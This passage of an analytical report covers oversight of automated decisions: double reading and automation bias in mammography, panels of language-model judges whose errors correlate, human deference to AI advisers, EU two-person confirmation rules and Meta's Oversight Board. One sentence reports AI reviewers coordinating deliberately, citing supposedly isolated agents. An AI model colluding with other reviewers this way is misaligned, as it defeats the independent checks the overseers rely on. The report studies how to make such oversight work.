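When either reader could recall a woman, blinded readers found more cancers than unblinded readers but recalled more women. With arbitration, they found slightly more cancers and recalled slightly fewer women, although Cooper and colleagues regard the gain in cancers as inconclusive. The table also shows a drawback of arbitration that the English figures do not. With blinded readers, arbitration would have cut recalls by a third but lowered sensitivity by about seven percentage points, because the third reader dismissed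 some cancers that one of the first two had spotted.

That loss isn't inevitable. In another Dutch study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, double reading followed by a consensus discussion found 37 additional cancers, and only one interval cancer was a case that the first reader had flagged and the discussion had dismissed. In a discussion, the two readers can show each other what they saw, which may protect a correct minority view better than a third person's vote.

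Blinding second readers takes almost no effort if the software hides the first reader's verdict, but many programmes don't insist on it. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, British reporting systems let second readers choose to see that verdict, and current European guidelines make no recommendation on blinding. A review board that wanted separate first opinions would have to make its software hide the other members' votes, rather than let each reviewer decide whether to look.

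### AI as an independent reader

A 2026 systematic review, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, describes three ways to add AI to double reading. The AI can act as a separate reader, decide how many people read each mammogram, or mark suspicious areas for the human readers. Only the first approach keeps the AI's assessment separate from those of the human readers.

The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD (Dembrower and colleagues, 2023) tested AI as a separate reader. Two radiologists and an AI system each assessed the same mammograms, from more than 55,000 women, so the researchers could compare different combinations of readers. The radiologists did not see the AI's results until the consensus discussion, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. A high AI score could send a case to that discussion even if both radiologists had judged it normal. One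 radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, so the AI was about as useful as a second radiologist. Two radiologists plus the AI found more cancers than two radiologists alone.

This is evidence for giving a reviewer a partner who works differently, but a group of people still decided every disputed case. Human arbiters may dismiss a cancer that a machine flags but people can't see, and they will also have more disputes to settle. In two linked papers of March 2026, British researchers compared two human readers with one human reader paired with a Google AI system. Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* (2026) reports that the AI detected 25% of the cancers that had appeared between screenings, but that disagreements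 needed a third expert more often than when both readers were human. More frequent disagreement could mean that the human and the machine have different blind spots, which is what an agency would want, or that one of them raises many false alarms.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial gave AI a larger role. Its software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 9 or lower, and two read those scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

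The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Its final results appeared in January 2026 in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table's two figures for cancers found at screening come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 statement by an expert panel.

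| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether using AI would lead to more interval cancers, and its designers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The rate in the AI group was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI method passed the test, but the trial did not show that it prevents interval cancers. Lund University, which ran the trial, reports in *AI support in breast cancer screening* that AI reduced reading work by 44%. If the whole reduction came from dropping second readings, two radiologists read only about one mammogram in eight.

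The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but hard to interpret. Sensitivity is calculated by dividing the cancers found at screening by those cancers plus the interval cancers. AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 followed. Some of the other additional cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm, but finding either kind raises the measured sensitivity. The expert panel thinks the additional detections suggest a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most of these cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

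For a review board, the more important limit is that MASAI compared two complete screening methods. The AI group differed from the other group in how many people read each mammogram and in what those readers saw, so the results can't separate the effects of the two changes. The trial also didn't test whether radiologists can supervise the software. When the software gave a mammogram a low score, the second reader was dropped without anyone approving that decision. A method can also find more cancers overall even if its readers rarely notice when the software is wrong.

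### When both readers see the same output

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) tested how radiologists perform when the software is wrong. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right in 19.8% of cases, moderately experienced ones in 24.8% and very experienced ones in 45.5%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, also reports these three figures.

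Experience helped, but when the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the best group was wrong more often than right, so a majority vote would tend to confirm the mistake. In double reading, a case goes to arbitration if just one of the two readers objects. If readers erred independently, at least one of two very experienced readers would be right about 70% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 36% for two inexperienced readers. Both figures are probably too high, since a wrong suggestion that misleads one reader is likely to mislead the other.

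Dratsch and colleagues tested radiologists one at a time, whereas Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested the whole double-reading procedure. Three radiologists read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Two of them read each case separately, without seeing each other's verdicts, and every flagged case went to a consensus discussion. Six weeks later they repeated the work, again without seeing each other's verdicts, but this time both readers saw the same AI scores and marks.

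| | Without AI | Both readers with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged by at least one reader (of 379) | 318 | 295 |
| Cancers recalled after discussion (of 379) | 307 | 284 |
| Healthy women recalled (of 379) | 124 | 53 |

With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed. The net loss of 23 arose at the initial reading, when neither reader flagged the case and so it never reached discussion. Discussion did not add to the loss, since it dismissed 11 flagged cancers in each round. Blinding the readers to each other's assessments did not prevent the loss, because the AI gave both readers the same reason not to flag a case.

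The radiologists mostly used the AI to change their own verdicts from recall to normal. One reading position made 66 such changes and the other made 102, while only six verdicts changed from normal to recall. About two thirds of the withdrawn recalls were for healthy women, so the AI's advice was often good. In an ordinary screening population, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, avoiding so many needless recalls could be worth a small loss of sensitivity. An agency that built a board specifically to catch a machine's errors might not accept that loss.

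The study had only three readers, and the round with AI always came second, so the radiologists' reading may have changed for reasons other than the AI. It also didn't include a condition in which one reader saw the AI and the other did not, which would be the most useful comparison for a board.

In a January 2026 study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the first reader was either a radiologist or an AI. A radiologist acting as second reader saw the first reader's verdict and made the final decision.

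| First reader | Sensitivity, first reader alone | Sensitivity, final decision | Specificity, first reader alone | Specificity, final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 84.3% | 90.7% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| AI | 83.6% | 85.2% | 71.5% | 79.5% |

The AI and the radiologists started with almost the same sensitivity. A second reader raised it by about six percentage points when following a radiologist, but by less than two when following the AI. The second reader corrected many of the AI's false alarms, which raised specificity by eight points, but recovered few of the cancers it had missed. The pathologists who voted on tumour images similarly removed false marks without finding many new cells. But the estimate of the AI's sensitivity ranges from 76% to 91%, so the difference in missed cancers could easily be due to chance.

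These studies give a board reason to withhold the machine's decision from at least one member until she has recorded her own. Another option is for the software to warn a reader only after she has decided. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) evaluated a German system with a "safety net", which warns a radiologist who has read a mammogram as normal when the software rates it highly suspicious. Because the warning follows her first reading, it cannot replace it. But the same system also labels some mammograms as normal before she reads them, which could encourage the kind of omission error that Skitka found in the flight simulator.

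### Rare errors and test cases

The mammograms that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used had been read years earlier in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. The original readers found 61% of the cancers and recalled six of the 379 healthy women. The study's radiologists, reading a list in which half the women had cancer, found 81% without AI but recalled 124 of the healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was and subconsciously became more willing to recall women. The original readers were also different people and had more information about the patients, which may have contributed to the difference.

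This complicates the advice to test a board on cases with known answers. If an agency gives its reviewers a special batch in which half the machine's decisions are wrong, they will probably catch a larger share of the errors, and overturn a larger share of the correct decisions, than they do in their daily work. To measure their ordinary performance, the agency would have to mix planted errors into the normal caseload at about the machine's actual error rate. If 2% of the machine's decisions are wrong, a test with 50 planted errors needs 2,500 cases.

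## Tests of panels made up of AI reviewers

At half an hour a file, each member of a board would need 1,250 hours, or about 31 forty-hour weeks, to read the files for a 2,500-case test. An agency's full caseload may be many times larger. A language model can read a file in seconds, so an agency could have AI reviewers check every automated decision and pass only the doubtful ones to people. Developers already use language models, which they call judges, to grade the output of other models. Because a single judge has its own weaknesses, some developers have several models vote.

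### Three small models against one large one

The claim that a panel of diverse models judges better than one large model comes from *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), which compared GPT-4, then the usual judge, with a panel of three smaller models from different companies. Each model saw a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, and decided whether that answer was right. The panel decided by vote. The table gives each judge's agreement with human annotators on three sets of questions, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

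| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost about a seventh as much to run. But most of its lead over GPT-4 didn't come from voting. On Natural Questions, every member of the panel beat GPT-4 alone, and the panel scored only 0.014 higher than its best member. On TriviaQA the difference was 0.004, and on HotpotQA Haiku scored slightly higher than the panel. GPT-4 also seems to have been an unusually poor judge of this task, which mostly involves checking whether two answers match. When the researchers told it not to overthink, its score on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725.

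Voting had a clearer benefit in reducing favouritism. On one set of questions, each judge model overrated its own answers more than any other judge did. On another, the panel's errors in scoring the different models had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5. A panel can therefore reduce the effect of one member's bias even when it is hardly more accurate than its best member, much as Laux expected of human boards.

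### Nine judges and about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often the members of a larger panel make the same mistakes. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For example, a judge might have to say whether "The claimant lost his job" follows from "The claimant's employer closed in May." A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

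The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which by Kish's formula makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs. Kohli also simulated nine judges who made each kind of mistake as often as the real ones but independently of each other, and their majority was right about 94% of the time.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges would have produced fewer than one such pair. They gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of those. When any of them disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Unanimity was therefore useful evidence that an answer was right, but much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges. Independent judges this accurate would be wrong in only about 0.02% of their unanimous decisions, compared with 9.1% here.

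Kohli repeated the test on two similar collections of sentences, SNLI and AlphaNLI, and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses to a request. In the table, "MNLI" refers to the main test.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority of nine right | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
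| Best single judge right | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority right if judges were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The best single judge did about as well as the panel on MNLI and clearly better on the other three. But an agency can identify its best judge only if it has cases with known answers, and the best judge on one kind of case may not be the best on another. On MNLI the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so using all nine judges instead of one picked at random would have raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points on average.

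The panel could have got most of that independence with fewer judges. Three judges were worth 1.69 effective votes on average and five were worth 1.96, so the last four added only about a fifth of a vote in total. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised the majority's accuracy on MNLI only from 72.0% to 72.2%. The most successful stable method closed 10.5% of the gap between the real panel and independent judges, on only one of the four collections. Weights based on the correlations closed a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel less accurate on AlphaNLI.

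### Whether people would have done better

Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three collections of sentences, about twice as many as the models. This range corresponds to error correlations of 0.08 to 0.16.

The comparison favours people in two ways. First, Kohli simulated each human panel by drawing ten labels at random from the hundred that people had given each pair, so the panel is a group of strangers who change with every case. Three colleagues with the same training may be much more alike. Second, the comparison misses any mistake that most annotators share. If 80 of the 100 misread a sentence in the same way, their answer counts as correct, and a model that reads the sentence properly is marked wrong.

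Estimates for real experts look less favourable. In the English breast screening records, two readers' errors had a correlation of perhaps 0.46, although that may be too high. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but these estimates give an agency no reason to assume that three trained people would err more independently than three models.

Because the judges are scored against crowd labels, some of their shared "errors" are probably reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. Of the 51 pairs that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were among the third that divided the annotators most, and on 22 the most common human answer had less than half of the votes. However, ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes. They provided even fewer on RewardBench, which has fixed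 right answers instead of crowd labels.

### Newer models and other subjects

Several of Kohli's judges were already old models when the results appeared in May 2026, and better models might have fewer mistakes in common. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested this on the same three collections of sentences with a panel of 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. By Kohli's measure, the panel provided 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes on the three collections, fewer than Kohli's nine judges did on each.

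Under Kish's formula, these figures imply an average error correlation of between 0.43 and 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in the older panel. The newer models had therefore not solved the problem of correlated errors. The increase doesn't prove that models are becoming more alike, however, because the newer panel contained up to five models from one company.

Li and colleagues also tested how well the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion, which matters if reasonable people can disagree about a case. If 60 annotators out of 100 chose one answer and 40 another, a good panel would split in about the same proportion. The 32 models matched the human proportions as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would have. Even an unlimited number of similar models would do only as well as about four people.

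These are all short language tasks, whereas a housing reviewer has to apply rules to documents. The legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) are somewhat closer to that work. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of them correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Li and colleagues had 32 models decide whether online comments were toxic, a task closer to content moderation, and found about 1.7 effective votes. High correlation therefore also occurs in tasks other than sentence pairs, though exam questions and single comments are still much simpler than a disputed claim with a long file.

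### Sharing errors with the machine under review

The members of an AI panel may resemble the system they supervise as well as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) draws its largest body of evidence from multiple-choice tests. Among 71 models that answered 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. Among 349 models on a harder set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar errors. Two accurate models also tended to share more errors than two weak ones, even if different companies had made them.

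This is a problem for an agency that wants competent reviewers, because the best models are also the most likely to repeat each other's mistakes. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers to mark the others. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had given the same answer itself. It underestimated stronger models, because it marked down correct answers to questions it had got wrong. Some judges especially overrated models from their own company. Kim and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues, which examined this affinity bias and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

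Correlated errors could lower a reviewer's catch rate without changing its overall accuracy. Suppose one model decides housing claims and a second reviews them, and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the reviewer catches 90% of the first model's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, roughly the figure that Kohli measured, both are wrong on 4.6% of claims. A claim has only two possible outcomes, so the models agree whenever both are wrong. The reviewer therefore misses 46% of the first model's mistakes and catches only 54%.

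More reviewers of the same kind would help little. If three of them each caught 54% of the mistakes and missed the rest independently of one another, their majority vote would catch 56%. An agency choosing a review panel should therefore measure how often each candidate misses the decision system's actual errors. Low correlation among the reviewers is of little use if each tends to miss the kinds of errors the system makes.

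Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well applicants fitted a job, which resembles an agency's work more than a multiple-choice test does. They measured each model's error as the difference between its rating and a person's. The correlation between the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies was about 0.65. Part of this correlation is probably an artefact, because any mistake in the person's rating appears in both models' errors.

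They then simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants whom its model rates highest. If 20 firms chose applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm instead used a randomly picked model, so that some firms could use the same one, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the figure doesn't measure mistakes. But it suggests that even if any one of several AI reviewers could reopen a refusal, there could be many claimants whose refusals none of them would reopen.

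### Reasoning and discussion

The panels described so far voted without talking, and a discussion might let a judge that is right convince the others. In Kohli's results, the majority was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 MNLI pairs, but at least one judge was right on 229 of these, so a perfect discussion would have corrected all 229. The majority was also right on 430 pairs where at least one judge was wrong, and a discussion could have changed some of those verdicts to wrong ones. If it corrected half of the 229, it would be more accurate than plain voting only if it changed fewer than 27% of the 430.

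On 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian results, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly. This seems to leave even more room for discussion to help, although a lone correct answer can be luck. If 15 models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time without having any argument for the answer. Discussion can help only if the model with the right answer also has a better argument.

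When Kohli asked the nine judges to reason step by step before they answered, the average correlation between their errors rose from 0.391 to 0.456, and the majority's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. Kohli suggests that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors. The judges worked separately, so the experiment didn't test discussion, but the result suggests that models may produce similar arguments for the same wrong answer. If they did so in a discussion, each argument would make the error look better supported to the other judges.

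Discussion also removes whatever independence the first votes had. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) recommends that AI reviewers record their assessments before they see each other's. He draws on formal models of scientific communities in which more communication sometimes leads to premature agreement. The proposal is based on research about people, and he argues that it needs testing on AI agents, which may respond differently. The results may well be opposite for logic puzzles and disputed claims, as they seemed to be for human groups.

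AI reviewers could also coordinate deliberately, so an agency can't assume that reviewers run separately will vote independently. Törnberg's account of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents in July 2026 illustrates this risk.

### People who take advice from several AIs

An agency may prefer to have an AI panel advise a person who makes the final decision. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied this with 348 online workers in Japan. Each participant judged 50 cases of one kind, predicting whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year in 1994, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs, each with a short explanation, and gave a final answer.

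Each adviser was a decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases by a series of questions, rather than a language model. GPT-4o only wrote the explanations. Each adviser was right on exactly 70% of the cases, while people working alone were right about 64% of the time, so they could generally benefit from the advice.

People did better with three advisers than with one in two of the three tasks. In the income task, average accuracy was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. In the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of advisers made no significant difference to predictions of reoffending, and five advisers were no better than three in any task. With only 26 to 32 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the larger panel.

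How far people followed the advice depended heavily on whether the advisers agreed. The table shows the results for panels of three.

| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the panel's answer, panel unanimous | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Switched to the majority's answer, panel split 2–1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Kept a correct answer against a wrong panel, panel unanimous | 21% | 42% | 32% |
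| Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority, panel split 2–1 | 60% | 75% | 65% |

When a unanimous panel was wrong, most people who had been right gave up their answer, but a single dissenting adviser made them much more likely to keep it. In panels of five, one dissenter also reduced switching, from 67% to 38% in the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% in the dating task, though the fall in the income task could have been due to chance. But people who saw a 3–2 split were no more accurate after the advice than before it, which Tsuchiya and Baba attribute to confusion.

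Some of this deference was sensible, because a unanimous panel is usually more accurate than a divided one. With panels of three, people who had first disagreed with the advice ended up right at least as often when the panel was unanimous as when it was split. The same was true with panels of five in the reoffending and dating tasks. In the income task, however, people shown panels of five were right 56% of the time after unanimous advice and 75% after a 4–1 split, a difference that could be due to chance. The dissent also came from disagreements between the decision trees rather than being added at random, and the cases where they disagreed were probably harder. To measure the effect of dissent alone, researchers would have to show the same case and the same majority opinion with and without a dissenter.

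The danger could be greater with language models. In Kohli's main test, 29 of the 319 unanimous verdicts were wrong. Someone who treated nine matching answers as nine separate opinions would think such a mistake almost impossible. An agency could tell that person how often unanimous panels have been wrong on its own cases, and show them any dissenting opinion and its reasons. Making the advisers more humanlike seems to matter less. When Tsuchiya and Baba gave them faces, names and a conversational tone, neither accuracy nor reliance changed significantly.

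### What would make AI reviewers more separate

Choosing models with different training has done little to reduce correlated errors. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different families, and the closest pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. Changing the wording of the instructions, the order of the possible answers or the amount of randomness in the output made almost no difference.

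Choosing members for how differently they err works somewhat better. Li and colleagues compared every possible panel of five or seven from their 32 models. A panel of the individually most accurate models was never the best. Replacing one or two of its strongest members with weaker but less similar models could raise the majority's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. They picked and scored these panels on the same cases, so an agency should expect a smaller gain on new cases. It would also need a large set of cases with known answers to choose a panel this way.

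Reviewers could also see different evidence. Neither Kohli nor Li and colleagues tested this, because all the judges in each experiment read the same text. Dietrich and List's model gives a reason to expect that varying the evidence would help more than adding another AI model, because a misleading file misleads even an ideal reader. In the housing case, one AI reviewer might receive the payroll record, another the bank statement and a third the employer's letter. But each vote would then rest on only part of the evidence, so the reviewers would have to pool what they found, and the hidden-profile experiments showed that human groups do this badly.

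Giving reviewers different tools might make their judgments more independent without hiding anything from them. One reviewer could recalculate the claimant's income with an ordinary program while another searched for the legal rule. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that more reliable answers will have to come from better models or from grounding (having a model work from source documents), not from consensus. Its voting results support the conclusion about consensus but don't show how much grounding would help a panel. If every reviewer searched the same database, an outdated rule in it would mislead them all.

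The last option is to add people, though Kohli calls it an open question whether panels of people and models would be more independent. The closest evidence comes from breast screening, where one radiologist and an AI together found slightly more cancers than two radiologists did. But in that screening any reader could flag a case for discussion, whereas on a three-member board that votes by majority, two similar models can outvote the person.

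Suppose two AI reviewers and a human reviewer each miss 40% of a decision system's errors. The AI reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.4, and the human's misses are independent of theirs. About 26% of the errors would get past both AI reviewers. The human would catch 60% of those, or 15% of all the errors, but would be outvoted each time. If any one reviewer's objection could send a case to a fuller review, only 10% of the errors would get past all three. This assumes that the human judges each case before seeing the AI reviewers' votes. The agency would also have more false alarms to sort out.

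## Boards and two-person rules now set over automated decisions

Some organisations already have groups of people check their systems' decisions. The European Union will require two people to confirm certain biometric identifications, Meta pays for a board that can overrule its content moderation, and several AI companies have ethics boards. The laws and annual reports behind these arrangements cover the reviewers' powers in far more detail than the number of errors they catch.

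### Two people to confirm a match

A remote biometric identification system compares people it observes from a distance, for example through a street camera, with a database of faces or other bodily features. Under Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, an organisation using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* exempts systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate.

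The rule isn't in force yet. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the obligations for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same new date.

Laux objected that two people are almost always too few to pool their judgement, and suggested adding a third. But Article 14(5) gives each checker a veto instead of pooling their judgements, so the number of false matches that get past both checkers matters most. As a rough guide, the London police officers judged a system's matches correct three times as often as they really were. Suppose a system produces 100 matches, of which 20 are right, and each checker confirms 90% of the right matches and 50% of the wrong ones. One checker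 then confirms 58 matches, nearly three times the number that are right.

| Who must confirm a match | Right matches confirmed (of 20) | Wrong matches confirmed (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 18 | 40 |
| Two, with independent errors | 16 | 20 |
| Two, with an error correlation of 0.5 | 17 | 30 |
| A majority of three | 19 | 40 |
| All three | 15 | 10 |

With these numbers, a third checker would double the number of wrong matches if the three decided by majority. The wording of Article 14(5) seems to permit majority voting, because after a 2–1 vote two people have confirmed the match. A third checker with a veto would halve the number of wrong matches.

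Laux's suggestion works better when more of the matches are correct and both kinds of error matter equally. If half the matches were correct and each checker judged 80% of all matches accurately, giving each of two checkers a veto would lead to 20 errors in 100 matches, and a majority vote of three would lead to about 10. Most of the errors under the two-veto rule would be correct matches that at least one checker had rejected. The EU's rule makes sense if stopping an innocent person is much worse than missing a wanted one.

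Two checkers with vetoes can't recover a match that the system missed. If a search team is looking for a lost child and the cameras don't recognise her, the checkers have no match to confirm. They can only add to the number of missed matches, by rejecting some correct ones.

The protection also depends on how separate the two checks are. Article 14 requires separate verification but does not describe how to achieve it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes two ways to organise a four-eyes check in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), though it disclaims any legal interpretation. In a sequential check, the second person sees the first person's decision and confirms or challenges it. In a parallel check, both people assess the case at the same time without knowing each other's answer.

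The EDPS recommends sequential checks when there is time for reflection and parallel ones when independent judgement matters more. For biometric matches, the evidence from English breast screening favours parallel checks. Second readers there disagreed with a first reader's decision to recall less often when they could see it. A confirmed match is also a positive finding, so a second checker may be similarly reluctant to reject it. But parallel checkers still look at the same two photographs, so a close resemblance can fool them both.

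The EDPS cites Schikora for the view that a second person catches occasional mistakes, reduces individual bias and strengthens accountability. It doesn't mention that in Schikora's experiment, pairs of officials who profited from corrupt deals let more of them through than officials acting alone did. Two checkers with no stake in a match may behave better, but two security guards whose employer rewards them for catches would be more like Schikora's officials.

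Governments can waive the two-person rule for the police, although some of the clearest evidence that people check matches badly comes from police work. Article 14 also requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. But in Skitka's flight simulator, students who had been taught about the bias still followed more than two in five of the aid's wrong instructions. The article does not require anyone to measure how many wrong matches the two checkers let through.

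### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board comes closer to the collegial board in the housing example. It reviews Meta's past decisions, many of them automated, about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* reports that the Board began work in 2020 with academics, media veterans and civil society figures as members. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* states that Meta, then called Facebook, faced widespread condemnation in 2018 over its handling of personal data, hate speech and legitimate expression.

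Users can appeal to the Board once they have exhausted Meta's own appeals process, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board chooses which cases to hear, and a five-member panel examines each one. According to the Oversight Board (2024), members ask whether Meta's decision was consistent with its policies, values and human rights commitments. Meta must carry out the Board's decision unless doing so could break the law. The Board also recommends changes to Meta's rules, and Meta must respond to these recommendations but can reject them.

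The members' terms are designed to keep them independent. Each term lasts three years and can be renewed up to twice, and a committee of the Board proposes new members and recommends whether to renew existing ones. A member who rules against Meta therefore doesn't need Meta's goodwill to keep her seat. But Meta funds the Board through a trust, and the money it added in 2024 covers operations only through 2027. All the members therefore have an interest in Meta's next funding decision, and adding more members wouldn't weaken that shared motive.

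The Oversight Board can hear only a tiny share of the appeals it receives. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 558,235 appeals in 2024, a third more than in 2023, and 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. If five members each spent half an hour on every appeal, they would need about 1.4 million hours in total, the work of roughly 700 full-time reviewers.

The annual report doesn't give the share of cases in which the Board overturned Meta's decision. That share would reveal little about Meta's error rate anyway, because the Board looks for difficult and important cases. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms in the EU, works on a larger scale. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) records more than 24,000 disputes received in the year to March 2026. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases in which it could review the content.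 Users choose which decisions to dispute, and the Centre may have been wrong in some cases, so this figure doesn't measure the platforms' overall error rate.

Unlike the two checkers in Article 14(5), the Oversight Board can correct a system's failures to act, but only if someone complains. Meta had left up a deepfake of a local politician that contained hate speech against refugees, and the Board ordered its removal in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026). In another 2026 case, listed in the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, it ordered the removal of an AI-generated video that bullied a young Muslim woman. The video was part of a viral series of similar posts, so removing it dealt with only a small part of the problem.

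### From one post to a rule for millions

The Board makes so few decisions that it probably has most of its effect through recommendations. It had made 317 by its 2024 report, which describes 74% of them as implemented, in progress or covering work that Meta says it already does. The more detailed figures in the same report, from August 2025, are less favorable.

| Status of recommendation | Number |
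|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta reports implementation or existing work, without published proof | 47 |
| Declined, including after a feasibility assessment | 46 |
| Omitted or reframed | 26 |

Outsiders can therefore verify full or partial implementation for about a third of the recommendations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure, 80% of the 326 recommendations Meta had answered by the end of 2025, but this includes recommendations that Meta has only promised to explore. A Meta appendix covering 89 recommendations in the second half of 2025 lists 21 as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long-term work.

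A single recommendation can still affect far more posts than a panel could review. Meta used to remove posts that used "shaheed", an Arabic word loosely translated as "martyr", to refer to anyone it had designated as dangerous. The word led to more removals under Meta's content rules than any other. Meta asked the Oversight Board for guidance, and the Board advised it to allow the word in posts that contained no signals of violence and didn't praise a designated person or organisation. Meta changed its policy in response.

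The Board's data team then found that daily posts containing the word rose 19.5% among posts with more than 50,000 views. This suggests that people could speak more freely, but the team compared two periods without a control group, so the news may explain part of the increase. The figure also includes all posts with the word, so it doesn't measure how many wrongful removals Meta avoided.

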